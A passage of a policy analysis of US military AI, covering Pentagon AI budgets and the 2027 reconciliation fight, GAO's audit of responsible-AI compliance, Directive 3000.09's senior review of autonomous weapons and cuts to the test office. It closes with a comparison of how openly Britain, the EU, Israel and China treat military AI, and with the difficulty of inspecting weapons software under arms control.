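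GAO has identified a risk, not specific bad investments. The office's own data show that the services do fund the technologies it considers critical, though in varying amounts. The Navy may also know better than a central office whether it needs a mine detector more than a language model. But Michael's staff can't tell a sensible exception from a neglected priority without knowing what the services are funding.

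GAO wants Congress to consider giving the office "budget certification authority". The services would have to submit their research budgets earlier, and the Pentagon would have to tell Congress about any that the office judged inadequate. The Army, Navy and Air Force all object that this would cause delays, restrict their autonomy and create more work. Air Force officials also say the office already receives more data than it can analyse. This last objection is partly persuasive, because certification would give the office more budget data but not necessarily any data on how well the projects work.

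### Why nobody can state the total

Nobody outside the Pentagon can say how much the US military spends on AI, and it isn't clear that anybody inside can either. The spending is hard to measure mainly because AI is usually a component of something else. If the Air Force buys 100 drones for $2 million each, and each contains $100,000 worth of AI software, it has spent either $10 million or $200 million on AI, depending on whether analysts count only the software or the whole drones.

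Budget categories don't show how much is spent on military AI. For 2026, the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for "autonomy and autonomous systems". Toh and Ayoub explain that this category includes remotely operated drones and much else that isn't AI, but excludes AI used to predict repairs, manage supplies or do office work. Intelligence agencies may also classify their spending.

Toh and Ayoub suggest that AI-related programmes for autonomy and intelligence analysis could cost more than $75 billion. Their examples combine forecasts, money Congress has already provided and maximum contract values, and the total is not an annual figure. The examples include the full $22 billion ceiling of the Army's unsuccessful headset contract with Microsoft, and $25 billion for the whole of Golden Dome, of which AI is only one part.

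The published counts of projects are also hard to interpret because they measure different things. The 2023 count was over 800 unclassified projects, while the February 2026 count was 378 use cases. The later number is lower even though the Pentagon was expanding its use of AI during that period. The Army might list the launcher detector as three projects (the network, the camera and the work of fitting both to a drone) but as one use case. If five commands then adopted the detector and registered it separately, it would count as five use cases with no change to the software.

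The compilers may also have changed their methods. In 2022 GAO was still recommending that the Pentagon plan how to compile its AI inventory. Finding a trend would require counting the same kind of thing in the same way in both years, which outsiders can't do with secret lists. Even in a consistent count, a $1 million tool would count as much as a $1 billion one.

### What the 2027 requests show about priorities

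For fiscal 2027 the administration requested $53.6 billion for drones and $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, according to MeriTalk. Together these make up about 7% of a defence request of roughly $1.45 trillion. Executive Gov's *Pentagon Eyes $50B to Scale Autonomous Weapons Production* gives the parts of the drone request:

| Purpose | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Buying unmanned systems | 16.9 |
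| Defences against drones | 14.4 |
| Supplying forces under attack | 13.5 |
| Collaborative autonomy | 4.5 |
| Institutional systems and personnel | 4.3 |

Only the $4.5 billion for collaborative autonomy, about 8% of the total, is explicitly for making machines work together with less human control. Some of the other purchases probably include AI, but how much is unclear from the headings.

Year-on-year comparisons can exaggerate how fast this spending is growing. The drone request is four times the $13.4 billion that the Pentagon sought for autonomy in 2026, but the two categories cover different things. Fox News' *Pentagon Request Jumps From $225M To $55B For Drones* reports a much larger increase, more than 240-fold. The $55 billion is associated with one small office, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, but would pay for programmes across all the services, so comparing it with $225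 million a year earlier is a poor measure of the growth of military autonomy as a whole.

The infrastructure request is also large by past standards. In 2022 the Pentagon agreed to pay Google, Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon up to $9 billion for cloud computing. If the Pentagon had its own computers, that could ease the shortage of secure computing power that officials complain about. Many projects could use them, so the Pentagon wouldn't need to know in advance which project will succeed. But AI chips become outdated quickly, and computers bought too early may sit idle if the armed services have no useful software to run on them.

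A budget request shows what officials want, but not what they would give up to get it. Smith (2026), in *Pentagon Weighs Cutting Legacy Weapons to Fund Drones*, reports that in June Michael was prepared to give up some expensive conventional weapons to keep buying cheap autonomous ones if Congress refused the extra money.

### What Congress could examine under reconciliation

The appropriations committees normally question officials about individual lines in the defence budget, cut those they find weak and attach conditions to others. Budget reconciliation lets the Senate pass certain tax and spending measures by a simple majority, without the 60 votes usually needed to end debate. Under this procedure, the budget and armed services committees lead the work on defence, so the appropriators lose most of their influence. The administration sought $350 billion of its 2027 defence request through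 reconciliation, including $53.6 billion for drones and $46 billion for AI infrastructure.

As a result, the appropriators could examine only parts of some programmes. The Cipher Brief's *Congress Questions Pentagon Spending* describes what the House committee found about the F-35 fighter. The White House budget office had requested 32 aircraft in the regular budget and 53 through reconciliation. But it had put all the money for some components, such as radars, in just one of the two requests, and had subtracted all the expected savings from a long-term contract from the regular one. The committee calculated that the regular request would really pay for six aircraft.

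The same could happen with AI. If one bill funded the cameras for the launcher detector and the other funded the computers that run it, Congress could pass only the first and buy 1,000 cameras with nothing to analyse their pictures.

Legislators also learned late how the Pentagon planned to spend some of its money. Congress gave defence about $150 billion through reconciliation in July 2025. Betty McCollum, the senior Democrat on the House subcommittee for defence spending, said the Pentagon took ten months to explain how it would use the money. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 Department of Defense Appropriations*, the Pentagon reportedly sent an updated plan for the remaining funds in February 2026, more than seven months after the law passed.

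In Defense Daily's *Hegseth Pushes For Reconciliation With At Least $350 Billion For Defense* (2026), Hegseth argues that repeated stopgaps, bureaucracy and expensive older weapons crowd new investments and new companies out of the regular budget. He says a "one-time" investment through reconciliation would get around this, but he would prefer the regular process if Congress would provide the money that way.

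A one-time payment makes more sense for building a data centre than for buying drones. If the Pentagon buys $10 billion worth of drones that last two years, it will need about $5 billion a year to replace them. The Senate Appropriations Committee similarly objects that munitions manufacturers won't build new factories unless they expect steady orders. It adds that stopgap spending bills don't extend programmes funded through reconciliation. Reconciliation hasn't been fast either. Almost a year after Congress passed the 2025 law, the Pentagon had committed only half the money.

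Appropriators in both parties opposed the plan. The House committee called it "risky and uncoordinated", according to MeriTalk's *House Panel Advances $1.1T FY 2027 Defense Spending Bill*. In June Mitch McConnell, the Republican who leads the Senate defence spending subcommittee, said another reconciliation bill with defence money was "not an option". The appropriators have an interest in opposing a procedure that reduces their power, but their F-35 finding is specific enough for others to check.

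### The Senate's bill and the December deadlock

In November Senate appropriators released a defence bill of nearly $1.1 trillion. It would move almost $69 billion into the regular budget, about a fifth of the $350 billion that the administration wanted through reconciliation. This forced the senators to choose among the administration's priorities, and they favoured some far more than others.

| Purpose | Administration's request | Senate committee's bill |
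|---|---|---|
| Long-term munitions contracts | $43.4 billion | $40.6 billion |
| Golden Dome missile defence | $17.5 billion | $9.4 billion |
| Drones and defences against them | $53.6 billion | $6.2 billion |

The bill provides about 94% of what the administration requested for munitions contracts, 54% for Golden Dome and 12% for drones. The drone figures aren't fully comparable, because the request also covers logistics and personnel. Even so, the senators evidently gave missiles much higher priority than drones. MeriTalk's summary of the bill's technology spending includes no amount close to the $46 billion for AI infrastructure.

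The United States had used up many munitions in the war with Iran, and replacing them is an obvious need with known products and prices. A new drone programme is easier to postpone, so the senators didn't necessarily have evidence that drones work badly.

The reconciliation plan had apparently reached a "dead end" by early December, according to a headline in Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*. Trump still insisted that his request "cannot be cut". The government was running on stopgap funding that would expire on 11 December, and the White House had asked for the next stopgap to include exceptions for munitions, a new battleship and Golden Dome.

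Some Democratic leaders would rather pass another short stopgap and negotiate from January, when their party will control both chambers. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) describes a full-year stopgap as a distinct possibility. Without an exception for drones, a full-year stopgap would probably keep the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group at about its previous $225 million, whatever priority Hegseth gave it. Democrats have also promised to investigate Pentagon contracts and investments from Trump's first two years, so they may demand more evidence about AI projects before funding them.

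### A new command for autonomous weapons

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced a plan to change who sets the priorities. A new Autonomous Warfare Command, led by a four-star officer, would take charge of autonomous and robotic systems. Most US combatant commands fight with equipment that the services choose and buy. The new command would have "service-like" powers to buy and deploy its own, according to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Ties Autonomous Warfare Plans to Uncertain Reconciliation Funding* (2026).

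The idea of an Autonomous Warfare Command has support beyond Hegseth's office. In June, *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command* (Novelly, 2026) reported that the Senate Armed Services Committee had put a similar command in its draft of the NDAA. *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) explains that each service would also set up its own branch of the command.

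A command with its own money could justify funding the shared targeting tool, because it would compare the $90 million cost with the full $120 million benefit instead of the $40 million that a single service would gain. It could also stop three services from paying for nearly identical drones. Michael's office can't always prevent such duplication. Congress was interested in combining the services' separate projects on alternatives to satellite navigation, but his officials told GAO they lacked the authority to direct the services' investments.

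The plan's weakness is that it would make autonomy a permanent priority before anyone knows how much of it is worth buying. The command's generals, staff and suppliers would have reasons to ask for more autonomous weapons, even if tests showed that better logistics software or a larger stock of ordinary missiles would be more useful. The services might also resist training people to use drones they hadn't chosen, as the Navy resisted projects that didn't fit its own plans.

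Hegseth intends to activate the command by 1 October 2027. A Pentagon memo of 3 December calls for plans to name a proposed leader by early January and for work with Congress on the new buying powers. But it looked doubtful that the final NDAA would support the command, and the roughly $50 billion that Hegseth wanted for autonomous systems was in the stalled reconciliation request. Without that money, the command could still coordinate the services but could buy much less.

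### How much goes to testing?

The Pentagon publishes no figure for the share of its AI money that goes to testing, evaluation or studying whether people trust its systems appropriately. The closest budget category is "research, development, test and evaluation", for which the Senate bill provides $203 billion. This category covers all kinds of technology and combines the cost of building systems with the cost of testing them. Some testing may also be included in suppliers' prices. None of the five headings in the drone request is for testing, although any could include some.

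Part of this information may exist inside the Pentagon. GAO notes that Congress has given the Test Resource Management Center the power to certify the services' testing budgets, and GAO wants Michael's office to have the same power over research budgets. But certifying that a service has enough money for testing in general doesn't show how much of that money goes to AI.

The Pentagon appears to give testing a low priority. It has cut the test office's staff and left posts in responsible AI unfilled. According to Military Times, GAO found that the cuts meant weapons were reaching troops with "undocumented shortfalls" in their effectiveness, suitability and survivability. If so, weapons may have few recorded faults partly because few people are testing them.

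The share of a project's price worth spending on testing varies by project. Suppose the Army is about to spend $100 million on the launcher detector, and a thorough test has a 10% chance of showing that it is worthless. The test would save $10 million on average, so the Army should be willing to spend up to 10% of the purchase price on it, less the cost of any delay. For a familiar office tool with a 1% chance of failure, the limit would be 1%. These calculations leave out deaths caused by a faulty weapon, which would justify much more testing of the detector.

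The Pentagon has started looking for a better way to compare AI projects. *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned* (Peck, 2026) reports that in March the Defense Innovation Unit asked companies to propose a standard system for testing any supplier's AI. The system would compare how well people, AI and the two together perform the same military task, including when networks fail or an enemy tries to manipulate the model.

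Such a comparison would show officials what a project adds, which they can't learn from the number of its users. For instance, if analysts find 80 of 100 launchers without the detector and 82 with it, the Army might prefer to spend the money on something else. But the results have to arrive before the services write their budgets, so a test finished at the end of 2026 would mainly affect regular funding that starts almost two years later, in October 2028.

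## Are the Pentagon's own rules on responsible AI being followed?

The Pentagon has finished a little over half of its own plan for responsible AI, and most of the ten project teams that GAO surveyed had at least begun to apply the policy. It is harder to tell whether the Pentagon follows its stricter rule on autonomous weapons, because its best-known public statement about the required reviews dates from 2019, when a spokesperson said that no weapon had needed one. Both sets of rules depend on realistic testing, and in 2025 the Pentagon cut most of the civilian posts in the office that oversees it.

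### How much of the 2022 plan is finished?

The Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway of June 2022 turned the six tenets into 64 lines of effort, such as developing tools and procedures for applying the ethical principles at each stage of a system's life. Under the plan, the CDAO writes the guidance, while the military services and defence agencies do much of the work and find the staff for it. According to GAO, one of the first efforts they completed was appointing officials to lead the rest.

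In April 2026, 29 of the 64 efforts were still incomplete. That figure is only a rough measure of progress, because appointing an official counts as much as building a testing tool, and the figure doesn't distinguish nearly finished efforts from those nobody has started.

The CDAO's Responsible AI Division is understaffed. A 2023 memo authorised ten posts, including one for an AI ethicist, but only three were filled as of February 2026. If those three people had to advise on all 378 of the Pentagon's AI use cases, each would have 126. CDAO officials think the true number is probably higher, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases*.

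The Responsible AI Working Council, where components are supposed to solve shared problems, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. CDAO officials told GAO that the division had been too busy with other priorities, including guidance on generative AI and on managing AI risks across the government. Both are also responsible-AI work, so the division was neglecting the council to do other parts of the same job.

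Officials from four components told GAO that collaboration could have eased problems they had during the gap. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog post on the audit, gives two examples. The Joint Staff struggled to coordinate its work on the 2022 plan, and the Air Force, while setting up its own oversight, had difficulty learning what other components did. The council is meeting again but has no charter that assigns duties or sets how often it must meet, and GAO warns that it could lapse again. Military Times reports that Don Bacon, a Republican congressman, raised a similar concern in May 2025, saying the Pentagon often suffers from "too little clarity in who is responsible for what".

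### What the ten project teams told GAO

Between June and August 2025, GAO surveyed the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force, Marine Corps, Special Operations Command, Cyber Command and three defence agencies. Each answered questions about one selected use of AI. The ten uses included automatic target recognition and AI agents.

The words in quotation marks below are GAO's, as NPR quotes them in a report that KJZZ carried. The other answers come from EconoTimes.

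| Subject | Answers from the ten components |
|---|---|
| Whether requirements were "aligned with Responsible AI tenets" | Four said they were not |
| Whether the team had "identified risk(s)" of using the system "in an operational environment" | Six yes, four no |
| Whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment | Seven yes, three "don't know" |
| Whether the component's guidance sets up oversight bodies | Nine had done this or begun to |
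| Whether the guidance sets up oversight activities | Seven had taken steps |

News outlets differ on how far the four projects' requirements departed from the tenets. NPR reports that the requirements weren't aligned with the tenets, while EconoTimes reports that none of them were. A project with 20 requirements, 15 of which reflected the tenets, might fit NPR's description but not EconoTimes'. Either finding matters because a supplier has little reason to build something that the requirements don't mention.

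Under the policy, teams are supposed to look for risks, so the six that reported some may have been more careful than the four that reported none. Those four may have had safer tools, or they may not have looked hard enough.

The answers about monitoring are more troubling, because a detector can become less accurate after deployment even if nobody changes the software. If nobody monitors its outputs, the first sign of the decline may be a mistaken strike. But GAO's Alissa Czyz told NPR that some of the projects were at an early stage, and those teams may not have planned that far ahead.

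Some respondents described obstacles in written comments that a project team can't remove by itself. According to Bot Mutiny, a Marine Corps respondent said the Responsible AI tools weren't available on classified systems, where much of the most dangerous work is done. An Air Force respondent said suppliers' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics. A team using such models could want to follow the "traceable" principle but lack the information to do so.

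### How much can ten cases show?

GAO says that its results don't generalise to the whole department. It didn't choose the ten projects at random. Even if it had, finding the problem in four of them would give a 95% confidence interval of about 12% to 74% for the share of all projects with the same problem. The respondents were also describing their own projects, which gave them a reason to describe them favourably.

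The survey shows that some teams weren't applying the policy four years after the deputy secretary issued it, and it identifies some of the reasons. One project is enough to show that the tools don't work on a classified network.

The components answered GAO's survey in the summer, when the council was about to resume its meetings. That was at least four months before Hegseth's January 2026 strategy put speed first, so the strategy can't have caused the gaps they reported. GAO updated its summaries of the cases until March 2026 but did not repeat the survey, so nobody outside the Pentagon knows whether compliance has improved or worsened since the strategy took effect.

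The strategy also changed what compliance means. GAO notes that "Responsible AI" must now use models free from suppliers' usage policies that could limit lawful military applications. A team that replaced a restricted model with an unrestricted one could count this as progress on responsible AI, even if it knew less about the new model's errors. According to EconoTimes, Hegseth also told the CDAO to align existing AI policy guidance with his directives.

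### The Pentagon's response to the audit

The Pentagon agreed by email with both of GAO's recommendations, which were to give the council a charter and to address the division's staffing needs. It had done neither by 22 October, but GAO had published the audit only eight days earlier. There is reason to doubt that the Pentagon will fill the vacancies soon, because CDAO officials had told GAO they were unlikely to do so while their office was being restructured. The Pentagon did not answer when NPR asked when it would act on the recommendations.

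GAO has also asked Congress to consider ordering the Pentagon to carry out two older recommendations: define which organisations are responsible for which AI activities, and assign someone to identify the Pentagon's AI workforce, with a deadline. The department can hardly judge whether three people are enough for responsible AI if it doesn't know how many AI specialists it has elsewhere.

Three Democratic senators, Jack Reed, Mark Warner and Chris Coons, wrote in September that agencies seemed to be putting AI adoption ahead of effective governance, according to Military Times. The audit, which came after their letter, supports their concern about staffing but provides little evidence about the recent push for speed.

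### When an autonomous weapon needs senior approval

Directive 3000.09 is stricter than the Responsible AI policy because it lets senior officials stop a project. The Pentagon issued the directive in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. An official described the revision as "a clarification, not a major change", according to DoD ManTech, a Pentagon site. President Trump ordered another update, which was due by early September 2026. The Pentagon must notify congressional committees of any change, so they may learn of the update before the public does.

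The 2023 version of the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* applies to every part of the department and includes a flow chart to help officials work out whether a weapon needs the special review. If it does, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it before formal development begins and again before troops receive it. The under secretary for research and engineering must also approve it at the first review, and the under secretary for acquisition must do so at the second.

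| What reviewers must see | Before development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | A design that lets commanders and operators exercise it | Evidence that the controls, training and procedures let them do so |
| Limits on an attack | A design that keeps to the intended time and area, or else stops or asks the operator | Evidence that the weapon does this |
| Failures | Safeguards against tampering, unintended attacks and loss of control | Evidence that the safeguards work |
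| Testing | A plan for realistic tests, including what an enemy might do | Results showing reliable performance in realistic conditions |
| Law | A preliminary legal review | A full legal review |

The first review concerns designs and plans, and the second evidence. Emil Michael, who helps conduct the first review, also leads the Pentagon's adoption of AI, so he has to judge the kind of projects he is supposed to speed up.

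The launcher detector wouldn't need this review as long as a person approves every target. If engineers installed it in a drone that finds and attacks launchers by itself, the drone would need both approvals, because the directive covers autonomous weapons made by modifying existing ones.

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* requires a new review of an approved weapon if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or likely enemy countermeasures differ "substantially" from what officials approved. The rule is meant to prevent an update from turning a tested system into an untested one, but "substantially" is open to interpretation. If engineers retrained the drone's network to recognise launchers under camouflage nets, they would have changed the algorithm in response to a countermeasure, but the drone's managers could argue that it was still doing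 the same job. With monthly updates, they would face this question 12 times a year.

### Which weapons are exempt?

The directive exempts several kinds of autonomous weapon from the senior review:

- supervised weapons that defend crewed bases, ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks
- supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, which the Pentagon added in 2023
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment, such as some forms of electronic jamming.

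The first exemption makes sense for a gun that has seconds to stop a missile, but it is not evidence that such weapons are safe. Patriot, a defensive system of this kind, misidentified friendly aircraft in Iraq in 2003.

The directive doesn't cover cyber weapons. Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon official in charge of the policy, told DefenseScoop (2023) that other policies already covered them. He also said that laboratory work, pre-prototypes and field experiments don't need the review, according to SOFREP, a military news site. At the time, this exempted some of the most advanced projects from review, including the Air Force's planned drone wingmen and the Navy's Sea Hunter, an uncrewed ship.

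Researchers need freedom to experiment before they know whether the result will be a weapon. But it is harder to tell an experiment from a deployment when projects move quickly. Swarm Forge, for example, took drone capabilities from development to trained operators in 90 days. The public doesn't know whether any of those drones could select and attack targets by themselves or, if so, whether officials reviewed them.

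The deputy secretary can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need", although the weapon still needs a legal review. Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, calls the waiver a significant loophole. Since 2025 the Pentagon has had to tell Congress about waivers, so legislators can object to them, but the public may not hear of them.

### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" leaves open

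The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The phrase "human in the loop" never appears in Pentagon policy, as CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* points out.

The directive requires the weapons to respect limits on time and area but doesn't set a maximum for either. It also doesn't specify how many weapons one person may supervise, how recent the intelligence must be or how well the operator must understand the system. Suppose one officer checks a recent photograph of a marked field, then sends a single drone to search it for ten minutes. Another sends 50 drones to search a province for 12 hours. Both have used judgment in deciding to launch, but the second knows much less about what the drones will encounter.

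Some vagueness is reasonable, because a rule that suited a drone hunting launchers would be unworkable for a ship under missile attack. Owen Daniels of CSET gave Military Times a stricter interpretation, saying that appropriate judgment requires a robust understanding of a system's operating boundaries, gained through development, testing and training. An operator who knew how to launch the drones but not when they failed would not meet that standard. Reviewers could adopt this interpretation, but outsiders can't tell whether they have without seeing their decisions.

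### Has any weapon needed the review?

In 2019, seven years after the Pentagon issued the directive, a spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to go through the senior review, according to Human Rights Watch. The Congressional Research Service reported the same year that no weapon was known to have gone through it.

This could mean that the directive was working. If managers knew that a proposal would face difficult questions from three senior officials, they may have preferred to keep a person in control. CSIS describes the review as "incredibly rigorous", which would strengthen that incentive. It could also mean that autonomous weapons were still experimental, or that the exemptions covered all those the armed services wanted. The spokesperson's statement doesn't show which of these explanations is right.

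The Pentagon does not appear to have published a later count. Congress now requires a yearly report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, which should give legislators more information, but the public still has only a figure from before the war in Ukraine, the war with Iran and the recent growth in drone spending. If the number of reviews is still zero, either the Pentagon has fielded no weapons that need the review, or it has waived or ignored the rule. If it is 20, the public should know that the reviews exist, even if the weapons' names must stay secret.

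### How large were the cuts to the test office?

Congress created the test office in 1983 after scandals that included rifles that malfunctioned in Vietnam and an anti-aircraft gun that failed its tests. On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered it to eliminate functions the law did not require and to reduce its staff. Published figures for the staff cut range from about half to three-quarters, mostly because they include different people.

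| What is counted | Before | After | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| People employed, including military staff | 94 | 46 | 51% |
| Authorised civilian posts, in the total quoted from GAO | 126 | 30 | 76% |
| Civilian posts in GAO's breakdown by work area, June 2025 | 89 | 30 | 66% |
| The same breakdown, January 2026 | 89 | 45 | 49% |
| Programmes on the oversight list | 265 | 173 | 35% |

The figure of 94 comes from a defence official quoted in Defense News' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader*. Hegseth's order provided for 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports the loss of nearly 100 civilian posts, which fits the fall from 126 to 30.

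The breakdown in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) adds up to 89 posts before the order, not 126, and GAO doesn't explain the difference there. In the August letter from Senator Warren's office, Warren and Norcross put the reduction at about 74%, which may include contractors, whose support the order also ended.

"Halved" therefore fairly describes the fall in the number of people employed, and also the fall in civilian posts by January 2026, after a partial recovery. "Cut by three-quarters" describes the initial loss of authorised civilian posts. Both are accurate, but a reader who saw only the second would not know that the number of posts had partly recovered.

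The oversight list lost 92 programmes between fiscal 2024 and fiscal 2025, which is probably the source of the rounded figure of 90. GAO found that several factors contributed, so the staff cuts may not explain every removal. The shorter list didn't fully make up for the cuts. GAO's breakdown works out to about three programmes per civilian post before the order, almost six just after it and nearly four in January 2026. Those posts include administrative staff, so the people who assess weapons had more programmes each than these averages suggest.

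Staff who remained after the cuts to the Pentagon's testing oversight office told GAO that they had to cover more programmes, or programmes outside their expertise. They also had trouble getting test data for about two months when the office stopped work on a support contract. Some worried that the military services might use the fast-track route for new weapons to avoid realistic tests. Losing colleagues may have affected how staff saw the cuts, but GAO also concluded that the cuts had reduced the office's ability to oversee testing.

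The budget figures are less certain. Warren and Norcross say the 2025 reorganisation cut the office's budget by almost 80%. Lebanon24, a Lebanese news site summarising an article in Responsible Statecraft, reports that the administration proposed a two-thirds cut for 2027, but doesn't specify the baseline. If the cut is from the original budget, the office would keep a third of that budget, which is more than it had after the 2025 cut. If it is from the already reduced budget, the office would keep only about 7% of the original.

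### Why the Pentagon cut the office

Hegseth said an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons and wasted resources. The Pentagon estimated the changes would save more than $300 million a year. The military services have their own test teams, so cutting the central office didn't end testing. GAO found the reorganisation streamlined some processes.

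This is a reasonable argument against two offices doing the same test, but a weaker one against an independent office checking the tests. A service that has spent years asking for a weapon has an interest in a good result. The test office could question that result without depending on the service for its budget or promotions. The reorganisation removed the posts of its senior civilian deputies, who had also helped it deal with military leaders on more equal terms.

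The savings from the testing cuts equal only about 0.02% of the administration's 2027 defence request, and one failed weapon programme could cost more than several years of those savings. To justify the cuts, the Pentagon would need to identify which work was redundant and which delays that work had caused. Warren and Norcross wrote that by May 2026 it had provided neither this justification nor the analysis of the cuts' effects that Congress had required. GAO reported in June that the test office was studying its own workload, a year after losing the staff.

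Congress has since required the Pentagon to request enough money for the office to carry out its legal duties. The law leaves room for argument about how much is enough, but proposing another budget cut before the office has finished studying its workload would be hard to defend.

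## How open are other militaries, and can rivals be open with one another?

Several governments publish the rules their armed forces must follow when using AI, but they rarely publish how well a particular system works. Rivals have reason to tell each other even less, because an inspection thorough enough to prove that a weapon obeys a rule may also show how to defeat it. In September 2026 the states negotiating on autonomous weapons agreed that people must be able to understand how these weapons will behave, but they agreed on much less about what governments should tell one another.

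### Britain and the European Union

France, Britain, Japan and the United States have all published principles for military AI, as have NATO and the European Parliament, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. The principles are similar, and many call for personnel to understand the technology well enough, for instance because it is suitably transparent, explainable or auditable.

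Britain has also published some of its internal rules for putting its principles into practice. The main document is JSP 936, a defence ministry directive of November 2024 on "dependable" AI. It covers AI throughout the ministry, from office software to weapons, and requires the main defence organisations to appoint senior officers for responsible AI. It builds on a 2022 policy which said that complete transparency about every system was neither desirable nor practicable, but that the ministry should be as open about what its systems do as national security allowed. Because the directive is public, anyone can compare it with the Pentagon's rules. But it doesn't list the systems it applies to or give their test results, so outsiders can't check whether a given project has followed it.

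Britain's public register of algorithms does little to fill this gap. Government departments must use it to describe software that influences decisions about the public, but they may withhold information if publishing it would harm national security. If a targeting tool isn't listed, a reader can't tell whether it doesn't exist, falls outside the register's scope or is exempt.

The European Union's AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. EU legislators excluded them because national security remains the responsibility of member states, and because they considered international law a more suitable framework for AI in the context of lethal force. The exclusion depends on what a system is used for, not on who buys it. If the maker of the launcher detector also sold it to border police, the Act would apply to the police version but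 not to the army's. European citizens may therefore learn more about software that screens travellers than about software that selects targets.

### Israel's two accounts of its targeting software

In November 2023 the Israeli military used its website to praise a system called the Gospel for helping it produce targets quickly. Five months later, the magazines *+972* and *Local Call* published an investigation into another system, Lavender, based on interviews with six unnamed intelligence officers. The officers said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, that officers often spent about 20 seconds on each person before approving a strike, and that the army knew the software was wrong in about 10% of cases. If that rate held for the whole list, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 people, although the army did not attack everyone on the list.

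The Israeli military replied that it uses no AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database that helps analysts cross-reference intelligence, and said analysts must examine each target independently. Israel also says that its AI does not select targets without human involvement, but Marijan notes that these assurances have not satisfied people alarmed by the press reports. In September 2024, Human Rights Watch examined four of the military's digital tools, including Lavender and the Gospel, and concluded that they relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

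The two accounts are partly compatible. Software that scores people can be "only a tool" in the official sense and still work as a target list if analysts approve almost everyone it marks. Kahn and colleagues doubt the early reports of rushed approvals, but they can't settle the question from outside either. The most useful figure would be the share of marked people whom analysts rejected. Israel could publish it without revealing which phone records or contacts the software uses.

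### What Chinese specialists write

China publishes little about how its armed forces test or use AI. In a 2021 position paper, its diplomats called for human control over weapons and for safe, reliable AI, but gave no information about particular systems.

Chinese defence journals are more revealing. Sam Bresnick reviewed dozens of their articles for CSET in *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024). Chinese specialists worried about a shortage of realistic battlefield data, inadequate testing and AI that commanders would be unable to understand or trust. American auditors and officers describe much the same problems.

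The articles are weak evidence of what the People's Liberation Army does. Their authors may know little about secret projects, and a researcher who wants money for explainable AI has a reason to emphasise how much the army needs it. But the articles make it less likely that Chinese commanders are indifferent to unreliable software, which American advocates of speed might assume they are. If both sides fear that their own systems will fail, they share an interest in preventing accidents, even if neither will reveal how its systems fail.

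### When inspection is itself a threat

Armed forces hide their capabilities from rivals for the same reasons they classify them at home. Marijan adds that a rival who knows how a system works may be able to poison the system's data or interfere with its operation. A state may also hide a weakness to deter attack, or hide a strength so that its enemy doesn't prepare for it.

Some secrecy harms both sides, because it can stop two rivals from agreeing to build fewer weapons even when each would be better off with fewer. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that such agreements are rare because each side needs to see enough of the other's forces to know that the other is complying, but whatever it sees can also help it to attack. An agreement is possible only if some level of inspection would reveal cheating and still leave the inspected state secure.

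In a hypothetical example, two rivals agree that drones carrying the launcher detector must have a person's approval before they attack. One sends inspectors to check the other's drones.

| Type of inspection | Chance of detecting a forbidden version | Share of the drones that the rival could then defeat |
|---|---|---|
| Watch a demonstration | 20% | 1% |
| Examine the software under supervision | 60% | 10% |
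| Take a copy away and test it freely | 95% | 40% |

Suppose the rival won't sign unless it has at least an 80% chance of detecting cheating, and the owner won't let more than 15% of its drones become vulnerable. The rival would accept only the third inspection and the owner only the first two, so they can't agree, even though both want to. They could agree on a method that detected 85% of violations and left 10% of the drones vulnerable.

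Coe and Vaynman test their argument on Iraq's weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War, competition between the great powers in the 1920s and 1930s, and the Cold War. They calculate that these arms races account for almost 40% of the world's arming over the past two centuries. In Iraq, United Nations inspectors looking for banned weapons needed access to sites run by the security services that protected Saddam Hussein. The same access could help the United States find and bomb those services, so Saddam had a reason to obstruct the inspectors even where he had no banned weapons to hide.

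Nuclear arms control shows that rivals can sometimes find a suitable level of openness. Under the New START treaty, American and Russian inspectors could count the warheads on a missile while covers concealed their design. The treaty limited the number of warheads, and knowing that number did little to help either side destroy the missile.

The theory explains why states that want an agreement may fail to reach one, but some states don't want one. Better inspection methods wouldn't change Russia's position, for example. It told other governments in September 2026 that it saw no convincing arguments for new restrictions on autonomous weapons and considerable advantages in the weapons, according to the United Nations transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

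### Why software is harder to inspect than missiles

Weapons software is harder to inspect than missiles because an army can copy approved software onto 10,000 drones overnight, or replace it as soon as the inspectors leave. The only difference between a permitted weapon and a forbidden one may be a single setting, such as whether the drone waits for an operator to press a button. From outside, both versions fly and attack in the same way. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out that even after an attack, public information doesn't always establish how far a person was involved.

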